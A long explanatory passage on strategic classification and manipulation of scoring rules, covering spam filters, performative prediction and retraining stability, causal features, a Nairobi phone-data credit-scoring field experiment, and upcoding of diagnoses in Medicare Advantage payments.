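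Hardt and colleagues described their prices as rather arbitrary. The prices are the same for every spammer, although someone who controls many accounts can gain followers easily. They also treat each feature separately, although longer posts usually contain more capital letters. The model assumes that everyone knows the rule and finds the cheapest response to it. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) points out that in practice people often know only part of a rule. American credit-scoring formulas are secret, but advice about raising a score is easy to find online. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the theory to people who only partly understand the rule or how features affect one another.

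Even people who know the rule may not respond as the model predicts. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes two resulting errors, over-defence and under-defence. Over-defence means guarding against manipulation that never happens. If the designer raises the bar to 7 but the people at 5 and 6 do nothing, the rule rejects two qualified people. Under-defence occurs when people do more than is worthwhile under the model, for example because they overestimate their chances or fear rejection. A person at 4 who moves up 3 points to reach 7 will get in. Measuring what people do requires an experiment with real people, such as the one that economists ran in Kenya.

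### When retraining settles down

A team can retrain its filter on newer mail, which already contains the spammers' changes, but repeated retraining can lead back to the original filter. Suppose a filter blocks messages because of one word. Spammers stop using the word, so it no longer separates spam from other mail in the next batch of data, and the retrained filter ignores it. Spammers then start using the word again, and the next retraining produces the same filter as the first.

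Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when such cycles stop. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the data it is about. Manipulation is one cause, but the response to a prediction can also change the outcome directly. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data its use produces gives the same model.

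Perdomo and colleagues show that repeated retraining approaches a stable model if ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how far the data shift when the model's parameters change by one unit, γ measures how sharply the training loss curves upwards around its lowest point, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is 0.5, two teams that start with different models will be at most half as far apart after one round and an eighth as far apart after three, and both will approach the same stable model. If the ratio is 1 or more, the guarantee no longer holds, and the researchers construct cases in which retraining never reaches a stable model. A ridge penalty can help because it increases γ.

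They also simulated retraining with the credit records of 18,357 people, letting three of the ten features change in response to the model. Retraining settled within a few rounds when those features were hard to change, and failed to settle when they were very easy to change. The mathematical condition for settling was stricter than necessary. When the team adjusted the model one small step at a time instead of refitting it completely, the process still settled if the data responded weakly, even though none of the settings met the corresponding condition.

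*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that when the data respond strongly to the model, a single stable model may not exist or may be computationally intractable to find. The paper instead considers a mixture of models that is stable on average. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that even when retraining converges, it reaches the stable point only in the limit, so in practice a team stops once the updates are small enough.

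As in Frankel and Kartik's model, retraining can settle at a point that isn't the best one. In the ten-person example, a bar of 5 leads the people at 3 and 4 to move up to 5. In the new data, only one of the three people at 5 is qualified, so the team raises the bar to 6. The people at 4 and 5 then move up to 6 and join the person already there. Two of these three are qualified, so no other bar would make fewer mistakes on the new data, and the team keeps 6 even though it admits one unqualified person. A bar of 7 would make no mistakes once people responded to it, but on the data collected under a bar of 6 it appears to reject two qualified people. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, for suitable losses, stable models are close to the best model when the data change little in response to the model, though the guarantee loosens as the response grows.

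### Gaming, improvement and causal features

The examples so far involve only manipulation, but some responses to a score, such as paying off old debts, are real improvements. Common advice is therefore to use only causal features, those that affect the outcome, so that people must improve to raise their scores.

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) calls a response to a classifier improvement if it raises the true outcome, and gaming if it raises only the prediction. For example, an employer might favour programmers who contribute to open-source software. If contributing makes people better programmers, the rule encourages improvement. If good programmers just tend to contribute more, extra contributions will raise an applicant's score but not their skill. The same records could fit either explanation, so telling them apart requires causal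 knowledge that a predictive model doesn't provide. The paper proves that designing a classifier that encourages improvement is at least as hard as working out which variables cause which.

They also show that a non-causal feature can encourage improvement. In one example, a classifier uses only a feature that results from the outcome, as a test score results from skill. If raising the score takes less effort when people also raise their skill, they will do both.

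*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) examines how to combine such features. In its classroom example, studying raises a student's marks for both the test and the homework, cheating raises only the test mark, and copying answers raises only the homework mark. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 3 points to one. If the grade is the test mark alone, cheating raises it most. If the grade is the average of the two marks, an hour of studying adds 2 points and an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5. Averaging the marks therefore makes studying the best choice, even though neither mark causes learning and students can fake either one.

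This does not always work. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, half an hour of each would add 2.5 points to both marks, more than an hour of studying adds. Then no grading scheme that always rewards higher marks could make studying worthwhile. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this is the only obstacle. If students cannot get better marks by shifting effort away from studying, some weighted sum of the marks will lead them to study.

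Causal features do have an advantage when people's ability to change their features is unknown or growing. Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* that, under certain conditions, a classifier using only causal features can classify everyone correctly after people respond to it. Suppose borrowers repay if their income plus help from their family comes to at least 5. The family gives either 0 or 2, but the lender cannot see which, and requires an income of 5. As before, acceptance is worth 2 and each unit of change costs 1, but now people actually raise their incomes. Everyone with an income of at least 3 raises it to 5 and repays, while people below 3 stay where they are and could not have repaid even with help. If acceptance became worth 4, people with incomes from 1 up would reach 5, and they would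 repay too.

The result depends on two assumptions, which Góis and colleagues list as limitations. The unseen factor must matter only within a limited range of incomes, and people must be able to afford to move out of that range. Without the first assumption, dropping the non-causal features loses information, but the best causal classifier's expected loss still has an upper limit. There is no such limit for a classifier fitted to all the features in old data.

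In this example, someone with an income of 4 and a generous family still bears a burden, because they have to earn 1 more than they needed. Góis and colleagues find that applicants as a group can still gain from a stricter rule if being wrongly accepted would harm them enough later, as when someone defaults and loses their home. Milli and colleagues reached their less hopeful result for features that don't affect the outcome.

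When only one feature is available and faking it takes less effort than earning it, a single test cannot make honest effort the better choice. In *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers*, Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026) show that a series of gradually harder tests can make it so, because real ability partly carries over to the next test while faking has to start again each time.

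Following the advice to use only causal features would leave a spam filter with few to use. The sender's purpose determines both the words in a message and whether the recipient wants it, so the words themselves don't make it spam. A few features respond to real improvement, such as the share of recipients who complain, which a newsletter can reduce by removing people who never signed up. The value of most others depends mainly on whether a spammer can change them and still achieve the message's purpose.

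Language models have made many more features easy to change. In 2025 and 2026, a sender could use one to rewrite a message fluently in almost any tone or language, with different wording for each recipient, for very little money. In 2015, Hardt and colleagues assigned a high cost to raising the emotional tone of a post, 1 per standard deviation. Tone would now belong with word count, at 0.1 or less. Clumsy grammar has also become a weaker sign of spam. Senders still lose income if they remove links, phone numbers or payment details, and a language model cannot give a new sending address a long record of wanted mail.

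Filters can also use language models to assess what the sender is asking the reader to do, instead of counting words. A spammer can easily rephrase the request, but removing it would defeat the purpose of the spam. The model's assessment is still a score, though, and a sender can write text intended to influence it. Checking whether a machine wrote the message is of limited use, since a legitimate sender, such as a pharmacy sending reminders, may also have used a language model.

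## Phone-use data in credit scoring: a field experiment in Kenya

For their spam posts, Hardt and colleagues set by hand how hard each feature was to change. Three economists measured this difficulty in Nairobi by paying people to use their phones differently, then tested scoring rules built on the measurements. Their experiment imitated the apps that lend to Kenyans based on phone data.

### From call logs to credit scores

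Credit bureaus hold little information about many Kenyans, so some lenders use phone data instead. A background app records how the owner uses the phone, and the lender's model calculates a credit score from those records.

For each call, the economists' app stored the length, the time of day and an anonymous code for the other person. Engineers summarise a week of calls as features, such as the number of calls, their average length, or the standard deviation of daily calls, which measures how much the number varies from day to day. They can calculate each feature separately for incoming and outgoing calls, for evenings and weekends, and for friends and strangers. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) obtained more than 1,000 features from calls, texts, app use, battery level and location.

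A trader with many customers may make a lot of calls and have the income to repay a loan, but an applicant with no customers can make just as many calls.

Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report about a fraudster who spent months using 30 SIM cards to study a lender's approvals, then took $30,000 in one day. Ordinary customers also respond to lenders' criteria. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, qualifying for larger digital loans was among the five most common reasons for keeping savings in a mobile-money account. Some of this saving may make borrowers more creditworthy, since savings also help people repay. According to an earlier draft of the paper, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023), several lenders restricted lending after experiencing manipulation.

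Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi (2026) describe more recent practice in *Risk, Data, Alignment*, based on nine months of fieldwork in Nairobi in 2025. They cite a World Bank finding that 32 percent of Kenyan adults borrow from mobile-money providers, and reports of default rates on digital loans as high as 40 percent. Borrowers who have trouble repaying change their SIM cards or borrow elsewhere to pay off the old loan. Lenders have responded with more algorithmic scoring and new data about local borrowing habits, which data teams assemble partly through technical and legal workarounds.

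### Paying people to change one behaviour

Financial regulations prevented the economists from making real loans, so their app, Smart Sensing, paid rewards instead. They worked with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, to recruit 1,557 adults who owned smartphones and installed the app. The study ran for 27 weeks, with a break over Christmas, and ended in January 2020.

In some weeks, participants received a flat payment whatever they did, so the researchers could observe how they normally used their phones. In other weeks, the app paid each participant for one behaviour. For example, it might pay 3 Kenyan shillings (about 3 US cents) for every text sent after 6 pm. The researchers assigned the behaviour and the rate at random. Some rates were negative, so each call a participant received, for example, might reduce the payment.

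Because the researchers assigned rewards at random, they could attribute differences in texting between people with high and low rewards to the reward itself. If costs are quadratic, as in Hennessy and Goodhart's model, a person changes a behaviour by the reward divided by that behaviour's cost parameter. For example, if a reward of 1 cent per call leads to two extra calls a week, the cost parameter is 0.5. Participants' responses grew roughly in proportion to the reward, as the model predicts, though people reacted less to deductions than to payments.

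The appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) lists the estimated costs for dozens of behaviours. The last column below shows a typical participant's response, calculated as 1 cent divided by the cost parameter.

| Behaviour | Cost parameter | Extra per week for a reward of 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Text sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Text received | 0.037 | 27 |
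| Call made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Call received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Call with someone not in the contact list | 1.93 | 0.5 |
| Text received on the busiest day | 3.47 | 0.3 |
| Second of average call length | 3,108,632 | Almost none |

Texts are much easier to change than calls, probably because they cost less to send. Outgoing communication is easier to change than incoming, which requires someone else's help, although the difference is small for texts. Simple counts and averages are easier to change than standard deviations. People can raise their average call length by staying on the line longer, but to raise the standard deviation they have to understand what it measures and mix long calls with short ones.

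The estimates are less precise than they look in the table. In a separate regression, each extra cent of reward led to about 25 more texts, with a standard error of 16. The costs are also in different units, so a second of average call length isn't directly comparable with a text. The very large figure for call length means hardly anyone changed it, and the estimation method pushes uncertain costs upwards.

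That figure may also reflect how little time participants had to think of tricks. The researchers later asked 171 people, most of them online survey workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to such rewards. One commented that they would call a friend and leave the line open all day if the app paid by the second. If participants had discovered this trick and told each other, average call length might have become one of the easiest features to change.

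Participants also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour. Those who described their technical skills as advanced found it about 9 percent easier than the others. When differences that the survey did not capture are included, someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. The differences were largest for the behaviours that were easiest to change on average. This makes texts an unreliable feature, because people can change them a lot and some will change them much more than others. Frankel and Kartik found this kind of variation the most damaging.

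### Choosing weights that fit after people respond

Like Hennessy and Goodhart's procedure, Björkegren and colleagues' "strategy-robust" method is designed to find weights that will predict well after people respond to them. The researchers started with each participant's normal behaviour, taken from the flat-payment weeks, and a known label, such as the monthly income they had reported in a survey.

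For any candidate set of weights, their program predicts how each person would change each feature:

new value = normal value + (weight × gaming ability) / cost parameter

Gaming ability is 1 for a typical person and higher for people who find manipulation easier. Future applicants' gaming ability is unknown, so the program repeats the calculation with several random draws from the range of abilities seen in the experiment. It then searches for the weights that give the smallest average squared error on the resulting values.

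In one of the paper's simulations, the true weights of three features are 3, 0.1 and 0.1. Ordinary regression recovers them almost exactly and has an average squared error of 0.25 on unmanipulated data. The cost parameter of the most important feature is 1 for half the people and 0.1 for the rest. When people learn that the feature's weight is 3, the first group shifts it by 3 and the second by 30, which inflates their scores by 9 and 90 points. The average squared error rises to about 4,200.

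Retraining does not solve the problem in this simulation. The weight on the most important feature drops to about zero, returns to 3, and is still swinging between high and low values after 1,000 rounds. Retraining on all the data collected so far eventually settles, with an error of 7.19. The strategy-robust method reaches an error of 6.86 without retraining, using weights of 0.29, 0.50 and −0.01. On unmanipulated data its error is 7.27, far worse than the 0.25 of ordinary regression, so a team that tested both models only on old records would wrongly choose ordinary regression.

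Lasso also ignores these differences in how hard features are to change. In another simulation, the better of two predictors is eight times as easy to change as the other. As the penalty grows, lasso drops the weaker predictor and keeps the one that people can more easily fake. The strategy-robust method moves weight onto the weaker predictor as manipulation becomes easier. Hennessy and Goodhart found that lasso limits manipulation, but they assumed that every feature was equally hard to change.

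The rules for predicting income in Nairobi show a milder version of this. In the flat-payment data, people with higher incomes made more calls and sent fewer texts. Lasso's rule paid 0.625 cents per call and deducted 0.395 cents per text. At the measured cost of texting, that deduction gives a typical person a reason to send about 11 fewer texts a week. The strategy-robust rule still paid 0.542 cents per call but deducted only 0.107 cents per text, enough to discourage only 3 texts a week. It also replaced texts received with texts exchanged in the evening, which are somewhat harder to change.

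### What happened when participants learned the rule

In the last eight weeks, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if their phone use led it to classify them as a particular type of person. The target changed from week to week, and included high income, intelligence, marital status, technical skill and number of friends. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a standard lasso rule or a strategy-robust one, and also randomized whether the participant could see the rule. Those who could see it were shown the formula in plain language and a calculator with sliders that showed how much different behaviour would earn. Every rule used at most three features, partly so that it would fit on a small screen.

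Participants who did not see the rule could rarely guess it. Only 38.5 percent of the estimated changes in their behaviour were in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with 75.4 percent for those who saw it.

The table shows the error of each type of rule, averaged over all targets. The error is the root mean squared difference between what the app paid people and what it would have paid based on their real characteristics.

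| | Rule secret | Rule disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Strategy-robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23 percent. The disclosed strategy-robust rule had an error only 9.3 percent above that of the secret standard rule, and about 11 percent above that of its own secret version. The difference between the two disclosed rules is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.021), and it remained when the researchers excluded anyone the app had earlier paid for the same behaviours. For income alone, with fewer than 100 observations per rule, the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.495).

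The estimates differ between versions of the paper. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an early draft, put the losses at 23 percent and about 8 percent, while the 2023 draft put them at 17 and 6 percent. The tables in the 2026 appendix give the same average errors as the 2025 paper. In every version, disclosure does much less harm to the strategy-robust rules.

The comparison is limited because phone use predicted the targets poorly even when nobody manipulated it. It explained under 3 percent of the variation in income. For intelligence, an ideal rule would have paid $10 to everyone who scored above the median on a test and nothing to the rest. Paying everyone $5 would have given an error of about $5, and the researchers expected the standard rule to have an error of $4.97 if it stayed secret. A lender with a more predictive model could lose more accuracy to manipulation, and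 it's unclear whether the same percentages would apply.

Second, Björkegren and colleagues chose the targets partly because the standard and strategy-robust rules for them differed enough to compare, a criterion they added after registering their plan. They acknowledge that this favours targets for which manipulation matters more. The 23 percent may therefore be higher than it would be for a typical target.

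### Simpler defences

A lender that cannot run such an experiment could drop the features that look easiest to change. Björkegren and colleagues used their model of participants' behaviour to predict how well this would work for disclosed rules. For income, the standard rule had a predicted error of $3.88. Limiting lasso to the harder-to-change half of the features reduced it to $3.60, almost as low as the $3.59 of the strategy-robust rule. For intelligence, dropping features made the rule very slightly worse because it removed useful information. The lender would still need to know which features are hard to change, and this test took that information from the experiment.

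Another way to estimate the cost of changing a behaviour is to ask people. The 171 survey respondents generally thought behaviours were easier to change than they were, and the correlation between their estimates and the measured costs was only 0.30. Even so, a strategy-robust rule based on their answers had a predicted error of $3.64 for income, but it brought no benefit for intelligence.

In simulations based on the experiment, retraining did less well than the strategy-robust rule. It came close after about four rounds but then got worse, and the model predicting intelligence ended up less accurate than before any retraining.

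The model overestimates how much manipulation harms standard rules. Across all targets, it predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed standard rules, but the actual error was $4.64. For the strategy-robust rules, it predicted $4.02, close to the actual $4.13. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that the method works by avoiding weights that lead to heavy manipulation, rather than by forecasting exactly how much people will manipulate. This suggests that rough estimates of manipulation costs may be good enough, which would help lenders because nobody can measure these costs precisely and any measurement goes out of date.

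### From weekly rewards to loans

The average payment for a disclosed rule was under $4, similar to a typical digital loan in Kenya at the time. But a borrower who plans to repay a loan gains only the use of the money, while one who plans to default gains the whole amount, so the people a lender most wants to avoid may have the strongest reason to manipulate. The experiment could not measure this difference because participants kept whatever they earned.

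In the appendix's simulations, the effect of manipulation depended on who found it easier. When the people the designer wanted to select did, manipulation reduced the average squared error of an ordinary regression from 24.6 to 20.5, because a manipulated feature was itself a good sign. When those people found it harder, the error rose to 80.1. The strategy-robust method had lower errors in both cases, 10.4 and 29.5, but it required knowing how gaming ability was related to the outcome. A lender would have to learn that from whether borrowers repaid their loans.

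Each disclosed rule also lasted only a week, while a lender may use the same model for months. Borrowers would have time to share methods, and websites could publish the best ones. But lenders often use more complicated models than a weighted sum of three features, and borrowers may struggle to exploit them. Björkegren and colleagues tested only linear rules, so the experiment does not show which effect would be larger.

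The difficulty of manipulating a feature can also change. If phone companies made calls free, the number of calls would become almost as easy to inflate as the number of texts. An app that sent texts automatically would remove most of the effort that inflating texts still takes. Björkegren and colleagues suggest estimating some manipulation costs from market prices, so that a lender could update its weights when the price of a call changes. Tricks such as leaving a line open have no market price, so the lender would still need to watch for features whose values suddenly shift.

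### Secrecy or disclosure

The usual defence is to keep the rule secret, and this worked in the experiment. Participants who did not know the rule seldom changed their behaviour in the rewarded direction, and the standard rule performed about as well as it had on the flat-payment data. But these participants had little chance to learn the rule. No one received a secret rule for a target after seeing a disclosed rule for the same target. Real borrowers can apply repeatedly and see which applications succeed, as the fraudster with 30 SIM cards did, and they can tell their friends.

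Secrecy is also riskier when mistakes take a long time to appear. A lender discovers that borrowers have worked out its rule only when they fail to repay, and by then it may have approved many more loans. In this experiment, the error is $3.78 if the rule stays secret and $4.64 if everyone learns it. The disclosed strategy-robust rule has an error of $4.13. On these figures, a lender that cares only about average error should prefer disclosure if it thinks the chance of a full leak is above about 41 percent.

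The lender could also use the strategy-robust rule and keep it secret. That rule's error was $3.71 while secret and $4.13 when people knew it, so it did at least as well as the standard rule in both cases. The small advantage under secrecy could be chance, and on the flat-payment data the strategy-robust rules did $0.08 worse. A lender that expects its rule to leak therefore has a good reason to use robust weights, but no reason to publish them if it cares only about accuracy.

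The reasons for publishing the scoring rule concern the interests of people other than the lender. Rejected applicants may want to know why they were rejected, and European data protection law entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. Mwesigwa and colleagues note that company secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to examine the assumptions and values built into these systems. Giving applicants only a vague description of the rule might discourage manipulation by those who are risk-averse, but it would leave applicants unsure how the lender had judged them.

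CDEP's *Manipulation-Proof Prediction* (2023), a summary from a development economics centre at Columbia University, calls the trade-off between transparency and performance small in this setting. That is fair for a 9.3 percent increase in error when the stakes are a few dollars a week. In lending, the same increase could lead to more defaults or to lenders refusing more people who would have repaid, neither of which the experiment measured.

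## Diagnosis codes in Medicare Advantage payments

The participants in Nairobi changed their phone use to raise their own scores. In Medicare Advantage, a US health insurance programme, insurers report their members' illnesses, and the government uses the resulting scores to decide how much to pay the insurers.

Medicare is the federal health insurance for people aged 65 and over and for some younger people with disabilities. In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service, while in Medicare Advantage it pays a private insurer a set amount per member to cover that member's care. MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, reviews the program every year. Its 2026 review, *The Medicare Advantage program*, counts 34.9 million members in 2025, or 55 percent of those eligible, and projects payments of $615 billion for 2026.

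If Medicare paid insurers the same amount for every member, insurers would profit most by attracting healthy people. Medicare therefore pays more for members it expects to cost more, and it identifies them mainly by diagnosis codes, the standard codes doctors use to record illnesses.

### From a diagnosis to a payment

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, predicts each member's spending with a linear regression. The features are age, sex, a few other personal characteristics, and whether the person's records from one year contain a diagnosis in each of a long list of condition categories. The label is what Medicare spent on the person the next year, which is only a proxy for how much care they needed. CMS fits the regression on people in traditional Medicare. It then divides each coefficient by average spending, so someone with average expected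 spending has a risk score of 1.

*Accuracy of Medicare Advantage risk adjustment at the plan level* (Johnson, 2026), a presentation to MedPAC, shows how to calculate the risk score of a 74-year-old woman who lives at home and does not receive Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes.

| Feature | Risk score | Predicted spending |
|---|---|---|
| Woman aged 74, at home, no Medicaid | 0.395 | $4,170 |
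| Diabetes that has led to chronic complications | 0.166 | $1,753 |
| Complicated vascular disease | 0.455 | $4,804 |
| Total | 1.016 | $10,727 |

The vascular code alone raises her predicted spending by 81 percent, from $5,923 to $10,727. The payment also depends on local rates and the insurer's bid.

Higher risk scores help insurers compete for members. An insurer that bids less than Medicare's local benchmark receives part of the difference as a rebate, which it spends mostly on extra benefits such as dental care. Johnson compares two plans with identical members and identical bids of about $900 a month, where the benchmark for an average person is $1,000. The first plan has an average risk score of 1.035 and receives a rebate of $88 per member. The second plan records more diagnoses, which raises its average score to 1.085 and its rebate to $120. The first plan may then have to charge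 a premium to match the second plan's benefits, or lose members to it.

### Overpayment without a false diagnosis

Traditional Medicare mostly pays doctors for the procedures they perform, so they have little financial reason to record illnesses other than the one that brought the patient in. In a February letter to CMS, MedPAC (2026) explains that when a diagnosis is missing, the regression attributes the cost of treating that illness to other features.

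Suppose 40 of 100 people of the same age have an illness that raises their yearly cost from $4,000 to $9,000, and doctors in traditional Medicare record the diagnosis code for only 20 of them. The people with the code cost $9,000 each. The other 80, of whom 20 are also ill, cost an average of $5,250. The regression therefore assigns $5,250 to age and $3,750 to the code. For these 100 people, the predictions add up to the correct total of $600,000.

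Suppose an insurer has 100 members exactly like these and records the illness in all 40 cases. It receives 100 × $5,250 + 40 × $3,750 = $675,000, which is 12.5 percent more than its members cost, even though every diagnosis is correct. The amount for age already covers part of the cost of unrecorded illness, so Medicare pays for that part twice when the insurer adds the code.

### How insurers add codes

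Insurers find extra diagnoses mainly through chart reviews and health risk assessments. In a chart review, staff or software search a member's medical records for conditions that the doctor did not report to the insurer. In a health risk assessment, someone asks the member about their health, often at home. A diagnosis from an assessment counts towards the insurer's payment even if nobody treated the condition that year, according to *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), an explainer from the health policy organisation KFF. Insurers often reward members for completing the assessments. Chart reviews raise payments for one member in six. In KFF's example, a chart review that finds morbid obesity adds nearly $2,000 a year to the payment for one man.

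Matthew Fiedler of the Brookings Institution (2026) estimates that chart reviews and assessments accounted for around half of the difference in coding between Medicare Advantage and traditional Medicare in 2023. The rest came from other sources, including diagnoses that doctors recorded at ordinary visits.

The word "upcoding" has a broad and a narrow meaning. *Understanding and Addressing Upcoding* (Dowd, 2025) takes its broad definition from the RAND Corporation: any coding that makes a patient look more complex than they would if payment did not depend on complexity. This includes recording real illnesses more fully. Others use the word only for fraud, such as reporting a condition the patient never had. Fuller recording still counts as manipulation, because the patient's health stays the same.

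The difference matters for enforcement because an auditor who compares the codes with the medical records can recover money paid for unsupported diagnoses, but not for true ones. In November 2026 CMS proposed audit changes that it expects will recover about $9 billion in overpayments per payment year, according to EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026). These audits would recover nothing from the insurer in the example above. According to MedPAC, it is often impossible to tell from the available data how much of the extra coding comes from fuller recording and how much from fraud.

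### Measuring upcoding

People who choose private plans may be healthier or sicker than those who don't, so comparing average scores in the two programmes would not measure upcoding. Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, instead used the average score of everyone on Medicare in a county. Moving people from traditional Medicare to private plans doesn't change the county's population or its real health. If the average score rises when they move, the likely reason is that insurers record more diagnoses for the same people. For example, if private enrolment grows by 10 percentage points and the average score rises by 1 percent, the people who moved must have scores about 10 percent higher than before.

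Geruso and Layton estimated that members of private plans had risk scores 6 to 16 percent higher than they would have had in traditional Medicare. The increase was largest at the insurers most closely integrated with doctors, such as doctor-owned insurers, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Upcoding inflates Medicare costs in excess of 2 billion* (2015), a press release about an early version of the study. The estimates would be wrong if a county's real health changed in step with private enrolment. They also predate the current risk model, so they are better evidence that insurers respond to the payment formula than of how much upcoding there is now.

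Johnson cites more recent studies comparing insurers (Curto and colleagues, 2025; Kronick and colleagues, 2025; Marr and colleagues, 2026) as part of a robust body of evidence that coding varies meaningfully between plans. In MedPAC's figures for 2024, eight insurers had scores more than 20 percent above those of similar people in traditional Medicare. In the same year, 16 percent of members were in plans that coded so lightly that Medicare's standard correction took away more than their coding had added.

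Johnson also checked whether risk scores explain why some plans bid more than others. After he adjusted for risk scores and location, a plan at the 90th percentile still bid about 40 percent more than one at the 10th. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in efficiency or profit, so the gap does not measure how inaccurate the scores are.

### MedPAC's estimates for 2026

MedPAC estimates that Medicare will spend $76 billion (14 percent) more on Medicare Advantage members in 2026 than it would if they were in traditional Medicare. Coding accounts for $22 billion of this. Members' risk scores are about 10 percent higher than those of similar people in traditional Medicare. CMS cuts every Medicare Advantage score by 5.9 percent, which reduces the excess to about 4 percent.

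A much larger share, $57 billion, comes from what MedPAC calls favourable selection. People whose risk scores overpredict their spending tend to join private plans more often than people whose scores underpredict it. Two women of 74 with the same diagnoses have the same score, but one may see a doctor every month and the other once a year. If the second is more likely to join a private plan, Medicare overpays even though both women's codes are complete and correct. Better rules about coding would therefore leave most of the $76 billion in place. (The two amounts add up to $79 billion because MedPAC estimates that private plans would cost $3 billion less than traditional Medicare without these two effects.)

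AHIP, the insurers' trade association, rejected MedPAC's earlier estimates in *CMS Effectively Rebuts MedPAC Estimates on Coding Intensity in Medicare* (2025). It pointed out that CMS analyses coding differences every year and had found the 5.9 percent cut, the legal minimum, to be sufficient. CMS reached the same conclusion again in April 2026.

MedPAC replies that CMS has the authority to make a larger cut and has never used it. MedPAC's estimate compares Medicare Advantage members with people in traditional Medicare of the same age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and living situation. It also assumes no excess coding for new enrollees, whose scores do not use diagnoses. The estimate could therefore include real differences in health as well as differences in coding, but CMS announced its conclusion without giving an estimate of its own. An analysis by CMS staff, summarised by KFF, estimates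 that coding would have raised scores by 1.5 to 2 percent in 2022, even after the cut, if the current risk model had been in use. KFF considers this consistent with MedPAC's estimate of 4 percent for 2026, because the gap tends to grow from year to year.

AHIP has a stronger case when it criticises MedPAC's projections. In 2025 MedPAC projected that year's coding gap at 16.4 percent before the cut, and a year later it lowered the figure to 12.5 percent. Its figure for 2026 is also a projection, based on data that end in 2024.

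AHIP also warns that lower payments could mean higher premiums or fewer benefits for members. Evidence from the latest change to the risk model suggests the effect is limited. KFF cites an analysis of the change's first two years, which found that insurers passed on 17 to 24 percent of the expected payment reduction through fewer benefits or higher charges. Rebates reached a record average of $2,660 per member in 2026.

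### Four corrections to the same example

The simplified illness from the earlier example shows how the main remedies differ. Each plan below has 100 members. Plan A records the illness as traditional Medicare does. Plans B and C record every case, and plan C has more ill members. Amounts are in thousands of dollars.

| | Plan A: 40 ill, 20 recorded | Plan B: 40 ill, all recorded | Plan C: 60 ill, all recorded |
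|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | 600 | 600 | 700 |
| Original payment | 600 | 675 | 750 |
| Every payment cut by one-ninth | 533 | 600 | 667 |
| Weight of the code halved | 600 | 638 | 675 |
| Code removed | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Model refitted on fully recorded data | 500 | 600 | 700 |

No row matches the true costs of all three plans. The right choice depends on how much plans differ in their coding and in their members' health.

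### Cutting every score by the same percentage

CMS reduced all Medicare Advantage scores by 3.41 percent from 2010 to 2013. Congress then set a minimum cut of about 4.9 percent for 2014, which rose to 5.9 percent by 2018. A uniform cut restores accuracy only if every insurer adds codes to the same extent, just as lowering the intercept for loan applicants works only if they all manipulate equally. In the table, the cut corrects plan B's payment but leaves plan A, which added no codes, underpaid by $67,000.

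The cut also does little to discourage coding. An extra diagnosis is worth 5.9 percent less than before, but it still raises the insurer's payment, and the cut stays the same however many codes the insurer adds. MedPAC's estimates of the excess remaining after the cut rose from 2 percent in 2016 to 10 percent in 2022 and 2023. In *The Game(ing) isn't Over*, Correa and Patil attribute the growth after 2018 to insurers' investment in technology and better coding practices.

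Some commentators want larger payment cuts for the insurers that code most heavily. CMS has years of records for each insurer and could estimate how heavily it codes, whereas a lender rarely knows how easily each applicant can manipulate the data it uses. Basing the cut on past coding would also make adding codes less profitable, because the added codes would lead to a larger cut later. CMS considered the suggestion for 2027 but kept the uniform cut.

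### Removing the most discretionary codes

CMS has also changed the model's features. Between 2024 and 2026 it phased in version 28 of its risk model (V28), which regroups the diagnosis codes and drops or limits some categories that gave doctors and insurers too much discretion. It limits some categories by giving them the same weight as a milder form of the disease, so an insurer gains nothing by recording the more serious form.

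MedPAC calculated scores for 2024 under both models and found the coding gap 8.8 percentage points smaller under V28 than under its predecessor. The reduction was largest for the insurers that had coded most heavily, whereas a uniform cut takes the same percentage from every insurer. A 2014 revision had removed some categories for the same reason and narrowed the gap by 2 to 2.5 points.

Insurers can still look for the codes that raise payments under V28. Correa and Patil report that companies now sell training, coding manuals and AI tools designed for the new model, and they expect insurers to adapt, as insurers did after 2018. MedPAC's projection for 2026 already assumes growth of 0.7 percentage points a year, the rate it measured under the older model between 2023 and 2024. If V28 has made new codes harder to find, growth may be slower for a while.

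Removing a code also discards information about who is ill. In the table, plan C receives $600,000 for members who cost $700,000, because nothing in the model distinguishes them from healthier people. This gives the insurer a reason to make its plan unattractive to people with the illness, for example by leaving their specialists out of its network. CMS checks its model by dividing predicted by actual spending for large groups, and it accepts ratios between 0.90 and 1.10. Plan C's ratio would be 0.86, which is below that range.

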